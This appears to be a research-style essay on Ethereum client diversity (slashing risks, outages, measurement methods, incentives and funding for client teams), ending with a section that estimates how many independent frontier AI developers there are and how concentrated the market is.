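The leak also operates on an invalid chain, where validators who refuse to follow X count as absent. If X has 50 percent of the stake, the others must lose half of theirs before X's users hold two thirds of what remains, which takes about three weeks. If X has 60 percent, the others need to lose only a quarter, which takes about two weeks, and at 65 percent it takes about one week. Developers therefore have days or weeks to fix a faulty client with less than two thirds of the stake, but perhaps only a quarter of an hour if it has more.

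Once the invalid chain is final, X's users cannot simply switch back. Their new votes would contradict their old ones, and Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by slashing, which means taking part of a validator's stake and expelling the validator. Edgington thinks their only reasonable course would be to stop voting and withdraw. But at most 256 ether can leave in each epoch, or 57,600 a day. If two thirds of the present stake had to leave, the last validators would wait nearly 17 months, or about half that if penalties had already halved their balances. Draft rules for Gloas, a later Ethereum upgrade, would speed up withdrawals.

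Slashing hurts users of a dominant client most. Under the Electra rules, a validator first loses 1/4,096 of its stake. It later loses a further fraction equal to three times the share of all stake that is slashed in the 18 days before and after its own offence, up to its whole stake. Suppose a bug makes a client cast contradictory votes. Each user with 32 ether loses about 4.8 if the client has 5 percent of the stake, and all 32 if it has 35 percent. Before Electra, the first penalty was 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ether for a validator with 32. It is now less than a hundredth of an ether, so almost all of the penalty depends on how many others made the same mistake.

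These rules give every operator a selfish reason to choose an unpopular client, but the reason is weak while disaster seems remote. eth2book's *Slashing* attributes every known slashing but one to operators who ran the same validator on two machines, and the exception was a deliberate attack. If an operator puts the chance of losing a 32-ether stake at one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is 0.032 ether a year. Staking that amount earns about 0.84 ether a year at the 2.63 percent yield EconoTimes reports. Many operators would not learn new software to avoid such a small expected loss.

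### Prysm, 2022

About 68.1 percent of validators used the Prysm client on 12 January 2022, according to eth2book. A bug in Prysm could have finalised an invalid chain within minutes. At the end of the month, *Finalized no. 33* (Ryan, 2022), an update on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, reported that the distribution of clients had not changed in six months. Ryan appealed to self-interest, writing "Be selfish (rational)! Run a minority client".

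Prysm's share later fell below two thirds. By May 2023 Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, was calling Lighthouse the majority consensus client, so Prysm must have had less than half. In October 2025 *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's own website, listed Prysm's share as about 31 percent. It is hard to say how much of the fall the appeals caused, since six months of them had achieved nothing measurable. The appeals also did not cover what would happen if everyone leaving Prysm chose the same replacement.

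### Geth, 2024

Geth owed much of its dominance to the loss of a rival. In Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*, the developer Mark Mackey recalled that Geth and another client, Parity, once had roughly equal use. Then an exploit froze about 500,000 ether held in Parity's wallet software, and the company stopped developing its client, which left Geth as the only practical choice.

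The Defiant's *Ethereum Software Client Centralization Sparks Concern* reports that Geth had 84 percent of the market by January 2024, up from 63.9 percent a year earlier. Part of that rise may come from a change in how people counted, because some sources describe the 84 percent as a share of computers and others as a share of validators, but Geth was well above two thirds by either measure.

On 21 January a fault in Nethermind, Geth's largest rival, took about 8 percent of validators offline for roughly four hours, soon after a similar fault in Besu. Many operators concluded that Geth could fail too and would do far more damage, and they began to name the companies that depended on it. Unchained reported that several big staking services probably ran only Geth.

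Within a week Geth's estimated share had fallen to 78 percent. Allnodes, a company that runs validators for customers, said it had moved all 23,895 of its validators to Besu. Those validators made up about 2.4 percent of the network, so one company could account for more than a third of the week's change. P2P, another operator, also moved to Besu.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ran all its validators on Geth, and at first said that no other execution client met its technical requirements. It promised in February to change, and in March announced that half its validators now used Nethermind. DL News' *Ethereum nears critical fix with Coinbase move* reported that this brought Geth's share to just under two thirds by one estimate, though gaps in the data meant the true figure could still be 73 percent. Binance, the world's largest exchange, had not disclosed which clients it used.

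Later in 2024, ETH Daily's *Ethereum Client Diversity Improves* reported that Geth's share had fallen below 60 percent and credited the big staking companies. By October 2025, *Client diversity* showed Geth at 41 percent, Nethermind at 38 and Besu at 16. Persuasion had succeeded in less than two years, though people outside these companies had no power over them except publicity.

Coinbase's size shows why the campaigners concentrated on companies. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 4.76 million ether at stake, 12.16 percent of the total, according to Coinbase's *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026*. Moving half of that to another client would have the same effect as persuading about 74,000 people with 32 ether each to switch. A large operator can also spread the cost of testing new software over thousands of validators, and its institutional customers may ask about the risk.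 Coinbase now publishes its client mix every quarter: 39 percent Nethermind, 33 percent Reth and 28 percent Geth.

Lido, a pool that takes ether from many depositors and assigns it to professional operators, had similar influence. At the end of 2025 its 36 main operators each ran about 0.71 percent of Ethereum's validators, together about a quarter. In early 2024 they had started publishing commitments to reduce their use of dominant clients. According to Lido, Geth's share among them had fallen to 37 percent, about half its level at the end of 2021.

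### Lighthouse passes half

Lighthouse kept growing while attention was on Geth. Lido put its share of the whole network at 50.95 percent at the end of 2025, about five points higher than a year before. In June 2026, Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* counted 7,719 computers running consensus clients. Lighthouse ran on 54.7 percent of them, Prysm on 21.3, Teku on 9.3 and Nimbus on 6.3. Execution clients were more evenly spread, with Geth on 39.5 percent, Nethermind on 27.2, Reth on 14.6 and Besu on 11.5. The effective number of suppliers was about 3.7 for execution clients and 2.8 for consensus clients.

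If Lighthouse's share of the stake is also near 55 percent, a crash in Lighthouse would stop the chain from finalizing blocks. If Lighthouse accepted an invalid block, the invalid chain could become final in about 18 days unless enough users switched in time. This position is much safer than Prysm's in January 2022, but still far from the community's goal of keeping every client below one third, which requires at least four clients in wide use.

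Lighthouse seems to have gained share mostly from Prysm. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025), by a researcher at the company Flashbots, found that the share of blocks whose proposers used only Lighthouse rose from 26 to 39 percent during 2025, while the share using only Prysm fell from 28 to 15 percent. The other consensus clients gained little. Even Prysm's outage that December caused no meaningful increase in the use of Lighthouse over the next two weeks, so most operators do not react quickly to a fault.

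Coinbase runs Lighthouse on 72 percent of its validators and Prysm on the rest, so almost 9 percent of all Ethereum's stake depends on Lighthouse through this one company. If Coinbase cut Lighthouse to a third of its validators, Lighthouse's share of the network would fall by nearly five percentage points. Lido's operators spread their validators more evenly, with no consensus client above 33 percent.

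The earlier campaigns could publicise an alarming threshold of two thirds, because users could lose money within minutes if a client's share passed it. A client with 55 percent poses a slower danger that is harder to explain. The campaigns against Prysm and Geth got each leader out of the most dangerous range but did not keep the market evenly divided afterwards.

New clients can at least gain some users. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* reports that some professional operators adopted the company's execution client, ethrex, in 2026. One of Lido's operators runs it alongside four other execution clients and uses six consensus clients. But Ethernodes found ethrex on only 32 of 5,661 computers.

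### How researchers estimate the shares

Votes and blocks are not reliably labelled with the client that made them. *Data Methodology*, a guide to the main estimates, describes several indirect ways to identify the client, each of which counts something different.

Fingerprinting guesses which client built a block from slight differences in how clients assemble blocks. Michael Sproul of Sigma Prime, the firm behind Lighthouse, wrote a program called blockprint that does this. Validators propose blocks roughly in proportion to their stake, so the method approximates each client's share of stake, which matters for finality. It can confuse some of the smaller clients with one another.

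A crawler instead contacts as many computers as it can and records the client each one reports. It counts a computer with one validator the same as a computer with thousands. If one company ran 991 validators on a single Prysm computer and nine people each ran one validator on their own Lighthouse computer, a crawler would put Lighthouse at 90 percent, although it had 0.9 percent of the validators. In practice, Lido's operators had an average of 381 validators per computer at the end of 2025, and as many as 6,967 on one.

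Most estimates of execution clients' shares come from asking operators. The website supermajority.info weights their answers by the number of validators they run. According to *Data Methodology*, these reports cover 59.4 percent of the network, and the site treats any unknown clients within them as Geth. It assumes that 40 percent of the remaining validators use Geth, 40 percent use Nethermind and the rest use smaller clients. That assumption contributes 16 percentage points to Geth's share. If Geth had 70 percent of the unreported validators, its total would be 12 points higher.

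Relays, which pass ready-made blocks from specialist builders to the validators due to propose them, provide a fourth kind of evidence. A validator's request to a relay usually identifies its client, but only the relay's operator can see the request, and some validators never use that relay. Vouch, a popular program that can consult several clients at once, also replaces the identifying details. By Data Always's count, Lighthouse alone served 45 percent of the block proposals for which the relay received requests, and it may have contributed to as many as 69 percent.

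| Source | Date | Lighthouse's share (percent) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Client diversity* | October 2025 | 43 | Blocks identified by fingerprint |
| Data Always | December 2025 | 45 alone, up to 69 with mixed set-ups | Requests to one relay |
| Lido | End of 2025 | 51 | Ethereum as a whole |
| Ethernodes | June 2026 | 55 | Computers found by a crawler |

Each row of the table uses a different method or sample, so the rows can't be compared to measure how fast Lighthouse grew between October and June. Lido's own series is a better guide. It rose from 47.96 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 48.57 percent in Lido's third-quarter report and 50.95 percent at the end of the year.

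Blockprint stopped during 2025, ending a public estimate that was based on stake and did not depend on operators' honesty or one company's private records. Old numbers have partly replaced it. *Client diversity* credits blockprint for its October 2025 figures, though blockprint had probably stopped by then. stakefish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* gives almost identical shares for Lighthouse, Prysm and Teku, so it may be repeating the same snapshot. *Client diversity* also puts Geth at 41 percent in one place and about 85 percent in another. A campaign that depends on public alarm needs a trustworthy number, particularly when a client is close to a threshold.

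### Paying people to use minority clients

Ethereum normally pays validators the same whichever client software they use. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (Ron, He and Monperrus, 2024) proposes paying more to those who use less popular clients. Someone first computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each client's code. Validators' computers then produce proofs that they have run that code. A smart contract on Ethereum checks the proofs, estimates each client's share and pays a bonus to users of the less popular ones. The bonus shrinks as the shares even out.

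A protected area of a processor could provide the proof by signing a report of the code it has run. This requires suitable hardware and trust in its manufacturer. A mathematical proof doesn't require that trust but takes much more computing. Ron and colleagues built a working prototype by modifying Lighthouse. In a test network whose simulated operators always chose the most profitable client, the clients' shares became more equal.

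That result shows that the payment rule works if operators respond to it, but it is uncertain whether they would. A 10 percent bonus would be worth about 0.08 ether a year to someone with 32 ether, hardly enough to justify an afternoon spent changing software. For a company of Coinbase's size, it would be worth about 12,500 ether a year. The bonus would therefore appeal most to the largest operators, whose decisions matter most. Payment also worked better than persuasion alone in the experiment with Google and Bing, where $10 got far more people to switch than an invitation to choose did.

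Cheating would be a serious problem. The prototype proves that a computer ran selected parts of a client, so an operator might run those parts to collect the bonus while casting its votes with a more popular client. Someone could also make small changes to Lighthouse and present the copy as a new minority client, though it would have nearly all of Lighthouse's bugs. A person or committee would have to decide which programs are different enough to count. If most operators used the same manufacturer's hardware for their proofs, that hardware would also become a shared weakness.

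Lido has tried a simpler version. In 2026 it published criteria for assessing its main operators that reward decentralisation, including a more varied choice of clients. Lido's *Staking Modules Updates* (2026) reports that the two most popular execution clients each had about a third of those operators' validators by the second quarter of 2026, down from 39 and 37 percent at the end of 2025. Lido credits the criteria, though Geth's share among its operators had already been falling for years. Lido can do this without cryptographic proofs because it knows its operators and decides how much stake they receive. Ethereum has no such relationship with its validators, many of whom are anonymous.

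## What several programs did for Ethereum when one failed

In May 2023 and again in December 2025, a fault in the Prysm client stopped many of Ethereum's validators from voting. Validators running other clients kept the network going both times, though in 2023 too few validators were voting for the network to keep finalising blocks. Between those outages, three execution clients on a test network had the same error despite having separate authors.

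### Two outages in Prysm

Each validator's vote names a block that marks the start of a recent epoch. To check that the vote comes from the right group of validators, a client needs a record of every validator's balance and duties at that point in the chain. On 11 May 2023, large numbers of votes named an older block. *Mainnet Incident Reports*, published by Prysm's developer, Offchain Labs, explains that the votes were valid but that Prysm had to replay part of the chain to check them. Its store of results soon filled up, so it repeated the same work many times. Teku had a similar weakness. Both clients ran short of computing power and stopped responding in time to the validators that relied on them. Some clients, including Lighthouse, send votes for older blocks when their execution client stops responding, so a fault on one computer could help overload another.

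On the first day, participation (the share of stake whose votes count) fell to 40 percent and finality stopped for about 25 minutes. On the second, participation fell to a record low of 30.7 percent and finality stopped for about an hour. Prysm had only about 33 percent of the network, so its failure alone would have left participation close to the two thirds needed for finality. Teku's failure explains some of the remaining drop. Missing blocks may also have contributed, because a vote counts only once a block records it, and at the worst point validators produced fewer than half of the expected blocks.

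Lighthouse kept running because it discarded the old votes. Offchain Labs conceded that this worked better on the day. But if the network had split, clients would have needed those votes to tell which chain had more support, and discarding them could have made the split worse. Prysm's developers had prepared for a split, while Lighthouse's had prioritized staying online. Nobody could know which problem would come first, which is a reason to want clients that differ in design as well as in code.

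The network recovered on its own. Offchain Labs estimates that validators lost 28 ether in penalties and at least 55 in missed income, or less than 0.00015 ether per validator. If Lighthouse's users had been running Prysm or Teku instead, few validators would have been able to build blocks during the overload.

A similar fault appeared on 4 December 2025, the day after an upgrade called Fusaka. It came from a change to Prysm that had run on test networks for a month without triggering the fault. Votes from computers that had probably fallen behind made Prysm rebuild old records, and some machines attempted the same work more than 700 times at once. Over about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 slots, the 12-second turns in which one of them can propose a block. Participation fell to about 75 percent, and validators lost about 382 ether in voting rewards.

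Ethereum kept finalising blocks, with about eight percentage points of stake to spare. Prysm's developers found that a setting in their current release fixed the problem, and announced it less than two hours after it began. Participation passed 95 percent by 07:12 UTC. If Prysm had still run 68 percent of validators, as in January 2022, only about a third of the stake could have kept voting, and finality would have stopped until enough operators changed the setting. Even then, this fault would not have finalised an invalid block, because it slowed Prysm but did not make it vote wrongly.

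Offchain Labs worried that operators leaving Prysm had pushed Lighthouse above 56 percent, though few seem to have switched.

### Three clients with the same mistake

Holesky was a public test network where client teams and staking companies rehearsed upgrades. Validators join an Ethereum network by sending ether to its deposit contract, whose address differs between networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) says that three of the five execution client teams failed to set Holesky's address correctly before an upgrade on 24 February 2025. EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* adds that one of those teams' clients tracked no address. When somebody made a deposit, Erigon and Reth processed it correctly, but Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block.

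Developers found the cause within an hour and quickly released corrected software. By then, validators with more than two thirds of the stake had voted for the bad block, and only about 10 percent of the stake was on the valid chain. The fault also harmed clients that had not made the mistake. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Lighthouse catches up after a restart by following the chain with the most votes, which was now the wrong one. His team had to add a way for operators to reject a particular block manually. Lighthouse also moves old data to more compact storage only after finality, so its store of recent data grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

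Developers discussed a plan to have the mistaken validators contradict their earlier votes. These validators would then be slashed under Ethereum's rules, perhaps leaving the others with enough stake to finalise the valid chain. One developer objected that owners of real ether would never accept slashing most validators, and that the main network could not survive three weeks without finality. A replacement for Holesky, called Hoodi, opened in March. Later that year the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development, announced Holesky's closure.

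The main network uses the standard deposit address, so the same error was unlikely there. But Holesky shows that dividing users evenly among clients helps little when several clients share a fault. Geth, Nethermind and Besu together had about 95 percent of the main network in October 2025. An invalid block that all three accepted could become final within minutes, whether Geth had most of those users or each client had a third. If only Geth, with its 41 percent, accepted the block, neither chain could finalise at first, and developers would have time to respond.

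### What separately written clients still share

Nine days after Holesky failed, an upgrade on another test network, Sepolia, stopped many execution clients from including transactions in blocks. *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (van der Wijden, 2025) traced the problem to the specification that every client follows. The specification told clients to expect one kind of record from the deposit contract, but Sepolia's unusual contract also produced another, so clients that followed it failed together. Validators had a fix running about six and a half hours after the upgrade, and *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) stated that the fault could not occur on the main network.

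Giving each team a different specification would not solve this, because the clients have to agree on exactly which blocks are valid.

Different programmers can also misread the same part of a correct rule, as Knight and Leveson's students did. In November 2016, Geth and Parity both mishandled a rule about restoring deleted accounts after a failed transaction, according to an Ethereum Foundation alert. Geth's mistake split the network, while Parity's occurred in fewer situations.

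All the clients must use the same cryptography too. In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, a mathematical curve used by some privacy tools and other applications on Ethereum, was no longer secure. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not at risk, but having more clients would not have protected the applications that relied on the curve.

Clients exchange messages through networking libraries that other people may maintain. Dapplion's *Lighthouse Update #43* reports that the Lighthouse team fixed five security flaws in such libraries, which other blockchains also use, in February and March 2026. The fixes took three mandatory releases in four weeks. Prysm uses a different programming language and different networking libraries, so a flaw in Lighthouse's libraries need not affect it. But both sets of libraries are part of one project, libp2p, and Blockworks' *Ethereum’s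 peer-to-peer backbone faces open-source funding gap* reported that the project was short of money for maintenance.

Most known faults seem to be confined to one client. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists about 40 faults in eleven clients around the December 2025 upgrade, with little overlap between clients. The clients are therefore not fully independent, but a second client still protects against many ordinary bugs.

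### Finding faults by comparing clients

Having several clients also makes faults easier to find, because a tester can give them the same input and compare their answers. In February 2025, a participant in a security competition reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for a cryptographic calculation. Nethermind passed all three of the reporter's test cases and Geth passed only one, according to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025). Investigators confirmed the fault about 75 minutes after receiving the report, more than two months before the upgrade reached the main network.

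*SpecTrum* (Jeong, Dan and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison systematic for five consensus clients. Ethereum's official specification is a computer program, and it leaves some conditions for a valid block unstated. For example, if a sum is too large for the space set aside for it, the program stops with an error, and everyone treats the block as invalid. A developer rewriting the specification in another language can easily miss this condition, because some languages handle the same sum without an error.

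The researchers wrote out 392 conditions explicitly, including 104 that the original had only implied. Inputs could break 281 of them, but the official tests broke only 130. The researchers generated 21,444 new inputs, which raised that number to 256, and ran them on all five clients.

The clients disagreed in 27 distinct cases. In 23 of these, the disagreement disappeared once every client ran its full checks on incoming blocks. The likely harm in those cases is that a validator proposes an invalid block and loses its reward. The other four disagreements persisted and could in principle split the network. The inputs were extreme and seldom arise in normal use, and the researchers reported every case to Ethereum's bug bounty programme.

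Lodestar departed from the specification in 24 cases, Prysm in 12, Nimbus in 11, Lighthouse in seven and Teku in none. On average, two clients were wrong in each case, which suggests that the same conditions led several teams to make mistakes. Teku did well partly because it uses a library that checks whether numbers are too large. Most of the faults involved conditions that the specification only implied, so stating them explicitly could prevent mistakes in several clients at once.

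Comparing clients' answers cannot reveal a mistake that all the clients make, because the answers still match. Mathematical proofs that code is correct can also fail, when the specification is wrong, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warns, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin sees AI-assisted verification as path to safer Ethereum code*.

The Ethereum Foundation wrote in November 2026 that AI was finding software bugs faster than people could review them. The Foundation has funded several AI tools that check clients against the specification. Dapplion reports a sharp rise in AI-generated security reports about the Lighthouse client, with enough of them correct that developers spend a meaningful share of their time sorting them. Every additional client needs people to do this work.

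### Who pays for the clients

Clients are free to use, so their developers need grants, donations or company support. In December 2021, the Foundation started the Client Incentive Program, which gave each of nine teams 144 validators staking 4,608 ether in total. According to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation launches incentive program for client teams* (2021), a team gained ownership of the ether over several years if it maintained its client and met performance targets. It could then keep the ether staked or sell it.

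At the 2.63 percent yield of September 2026, a stake of 4,608 ether earns about 121 ether a year. If ether were worth $3,000, that would be about $364,000, enough for only a few engineers. Selling the whole stake over four years at that price would raise about $3.5 million a year, but the team's budget would fall by half if the price did.

The program gave every team the same amount, regardless of how many users it had. That helped small clients survive but gave operators no reason to choose them. It also rewarded teams that had already delivered working software, so a new team had to find other funding first.

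The program ended in April 2026 without a successor. That June, Trent Van Epps warned of a "slow-burning funding crisis" that could lead to a shortfall within three to nine months. He had recently left the Foundation after five years of coordinating development and funding. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Former Ethereum Foundation Insider Flags Potential Funding Crisis*, he estimated that more than ten client teams, research groups and coordinators together needed about $30 million a year. He feared that experienced developers would leave and the damage would be costly to reverse by the time it became obvious.

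His estimate is plausible. At $200,000 a person, Lighthouse's team of 13 would cost $2.6 million a year, and ten teams that size would cost $26 million.

In 2025 the Foundation planned to cut its annual spending from about 15 percent of its assets to 5 percent by 2030 so that its money would last. It also wants other organisations to take over more of the work. Van Epps replied that such a handover needs planning. In *Ethereum core dev funding may hit crisis in months, ex-EF contributor says*, Stephanie mentions new institutions and Protocol Guild, which collects money for Ethereum's core developers, as possible sources of support.

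Validators could afford the $30 million that Van Epps wants. At September's yield, they together earn about 1.15 million ether a year. With ether at $3,000, $30 million is 10,000 ether, less than 1 percent of that income. But each validator benefits from the clients whether or not it contributes, so it has a reason to let others pay.

The Ethereum Foundation cut its workforce by 20 percent in June 2026, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026), but it kept funding some client teams. It supported Lighthouse from November 2025 to April 2026, then made another grant for May to October (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Its awards for the second quarter of 2026 came to $5.5 million, including that grant and one to Lodestar (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Most of the funded projects were not clients. Even if client teams received that whole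 amount every quarter, they would get $22 million a year. These awards do not include the work of the Foundation's own staff.

Six-month grants give a team much less security than ether it gradually comes to own. In early December 2026, with about three months left in the period Van Epps had warned about, developers were still preparing Ethereum's next upgrade, which they planned to activate on Hoodi on 15 December.

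### A new client's first users

ethrex was too late for the 2021 program. A common installation tool has included it since October 2025, and by July 2026 LambdaClass could name three professional operators using it on the main network. It took a lot of work to get even that far. An outside security audit lasted from January to May and raised 20 issues, all of which the developers addressed. Stakely, one of the three operators, tests less popular clients on Hoodi with more than 15,000 validators before using them for real. Two other installation tools still did not offer ethrex in July.

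Operators who want to use several clients are the most likely to try a new one, but for the same reason they run only part of their stake on it. Two of ethrex's three known operators run it alongside four other execution clients. LambdaClass acknowledges that ethrex "barely" registers in public estimates of client use.

Reth had a better start than ethrex. It was also not among the nine teams in the 2021 program, but by June 2026 Ethernodes found it on about one in seven computers running execution clients. ethrex may eventually be as widely used. If Geth failed now, ethrex's current users could keep only a tiny part of the network running, though its three professional operators have already tested it and could move more validators to it.

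## How many independent frontier AI developers there are

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how good a model has to be to qualify as frontier, because developers sell models of very different strength. Ethereum's clients all do the same job, so the only difficulty in counting them is finding out who runs which client.

### From 47 developers to three

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives the widest count, with 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. Many of those models are both worse and more expensive than some other model on sale, so the OECD also counts the firms that offer the lowest price at some level of quality. That number rose from two to eight over three years.

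In late 2026 the strongest public models came from three firms: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Earlier that year, Goldstein and Salib (2026) counted "three—maybe three and a half" in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, with Elon Musk's xAI as the possible addition.

Counting releases gives a much higher number. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the concentration index for organisations that released frontier models in 2025 at about 490, equivalent to 20 developers with equal numbers of releases. This measure ignores how many people use each model. Nearly all these developers are in China or the United States. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, so the effective number of countries fell from 3.4 to 1.8, though the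 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

Shares of use would be more informative, but the OECD notes that such data are hard to get, and the published figures cover different markets. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026. The concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to a rise in the effective number of suppliers from 2.2 to 4.8. The paper calls this moderate concentration, but 2,086 is above the American agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market. Among businesses that connect their own software to a model, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at 32 percent, OpenAI's at 25 and Google's at 20. If no other firm is larger than Google, the effective number of suppliers in that market is between 4.1 and 4.9.

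In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the world's AI use, according to research cited in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026). Its customers are also probably more willing than most to switch models.

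| What is counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Firms developing language models (OECD) | April 2026 | 47 |
| Effective number of developers, by frontier models released (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 2025 | 20 |
| Firms with the lowest price at some level of quality (OECD) | April 2026 | 8 |
| Effective number of suppliers, by market share (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | Early 2026 | 4.8 |
| Effective number of suppliers to businesses' own software (*The Inference Bottleneck*) | April 2026 | 4.1–4.9 |
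| Firms with the strongest public models | Late 2026 | 3 |

A company can buy cheap translation from dozens of suppliers, but it has about three to choose from if it needs the best available model for difficult research.

### Two forecasts

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards one or a few firms. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million, while answering one more question costs very little, so the firm with the most users has the lowest average cost. The same model can be used to plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one firm can serve many industries. Chips, good data and experienced engineers are scarce, and the earliest successful firms can secure them first. Users' conversations may also improve a model and attract more users, though Vipra and Korinek thought this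 effect "relatively minor" so far. They expected intense competition among less capable models, because computing costs would not keep newcomers out of that part of the market for long.

In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition among the leading firms but, as in their earlier work, think economies of scale and scope may concentrate the market.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, reply that whether a fixed cost is large depends on the size of the market. They roughly estimate that spending $1 billion on a training run and $5 billion on answering users' questions brings in over $10 billion in revenue. They also doubt that having many users still helps a developer much. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, so well-designed problems matter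 more than records of users' conversations.

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that followers catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a firm can spend far less than the leader and end up only slightly behind. For example, if a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05, a firm with a tenth of the leader's computing power has only 12 percent more error. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was far better than GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this sum leaves out the earlier research, but a firm copying the method would not have to repeat that research.

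If training costs halve every eight months, a $1 billion training run would still cost about $600 million six months later, and it would take more than two years to fall below $100 million. A follower only six months behind must therefore be offering a slightly weaker model or learning from the leader.

The forecasts also depend on how fast leading developers' spending will grow. In the industries Sutton studied, such spending grew with the market and left little room for more firms. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. If leading developers must keep up with that spending, a bigger AI market may still have only three or four of them.

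### Prices, turnover and the gap to open-weight models

Prices have fallen, as Goldstein and Salib would expect. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But cheaper computing would lower a monopolist's prices too, and some firms may be selling at a loss to win customers. A customer's bill may also rise despite lower prices, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, process far more text per task.

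Firms typically stay on the OECD's frontier of price and quality for only a few months, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a claim to the world's best model. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though Google had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017. That is better evidence that new firms can enter than the turnover among these four, which does not show that a fifth could join them.

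Weaker models have also moved closer to the best ones. Küsters and Kullas report that the gap between open-weight and closed models shrank from 8 to 1.7 percent on some tests in a single year. In 2024 they described the model market as winner-take-most. They withdrew that description in January 2026, though they remain worried about chips and cloud computing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the models of 2026 are closer to the leader than those of 2025. Arena ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers, and models within 150 points of the top handled 70 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter. On the usual scale for such rankings, though, a 150-point gap means people would prefer the leader about 70 percent of the time.

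In 2025, closed models still had 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic even though they cost about six times as much as open ones, according to research that Küsters and Kullas cite. The large Chinese share in July 2026 suggests that customers' preference for closed models can fade quickly, at least among people who use a service built for switching between models.

The best reason to doubt that leads will stay short is that AI can speed up AI research. Vipra and Korinek wrote that if models became able to improve themselves even a little, established firms that invested heavily would gain lasting advantages. Suppose one firm is six months ahead and its model speeds up its research by 50 percent. In the next six months it makes nine months' worth of ordinary progress while its rival makes six, so its lead grows from six months' worth to nine. The rival then has a model as good as the leader's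 old one and gets the same boost. It is still six months behind in time, but each month of delay now means a larger gap in ability.

A lead like this would become permanent if the rival could no longer earn enough from its older models to pay for the next one. The leader could also keep its best model for its own research, or use its profits to buy the chips its rival needs. Falling prices and frequent turnover up to 2026 do not rule out a permanent lead, because they mostly date from years when people, rather than AI, did the research.

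### Shared chips, clouds and owners

Most of these developers train their models on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has 80 to 92 percent of the market for AI chips, depending on how analysts define the market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63 percent of the world's cloud computing market in mid-2025, according to Küsters and Kullas. Programmers have built their tools around Nvidia's software, so changing chips means rewriting a lot of code. Google's chips are a credible alternative, but a developer that rents them depends on a competitor.

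The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's most advanced chips. If its factories stopped, existing data centres would keep working, so customers would lose no service at first, but nearly every developer would soon struggle to expand.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also finds the most concentration in chips and computing. Based on business ties between companies from November 2022 to October 2026, its concentration index is 0.054 for computing and hardware, equivalent to about 19 equal-sized companies, and 0.036 for models, equivalent to about 28. Both company totals are far too high to describe the market because the study counts business ties instead of sales.

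Cloud companies also own parts of the developers they supply. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, has a stake in Anthropic, which competes with Google's own models. Alphabet therefore loses less when a customer leaves Google for Anthropic than when the customer leaves for OpenAI.

A stake does not always bring control. Britain's competition authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 after finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Goldstein and Salib describe the two companies as fighting about as often as they cooperate. But a partnership can remove a competitor without a takeover. The US Federal Trade Commission has examined whether Microsoft cut back its own AI research once it could rely on OpenAI's.

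Mergers have affected the number of developers less than their size might suggest. SpaceX's purchase of xAI left the number unchanged because SpaceX had no frontier models and Musk already ran both companies. Google's 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind also left the number of companies unchanged, but it combined two separately managed AI research groups into one.

### Training on a rival's outputs

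A developer can catch up by asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The major developers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the answers, but enforcement depends on catching offenders. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a large enough finite penalty always stops distillation if the leading developer can detect it reliably.

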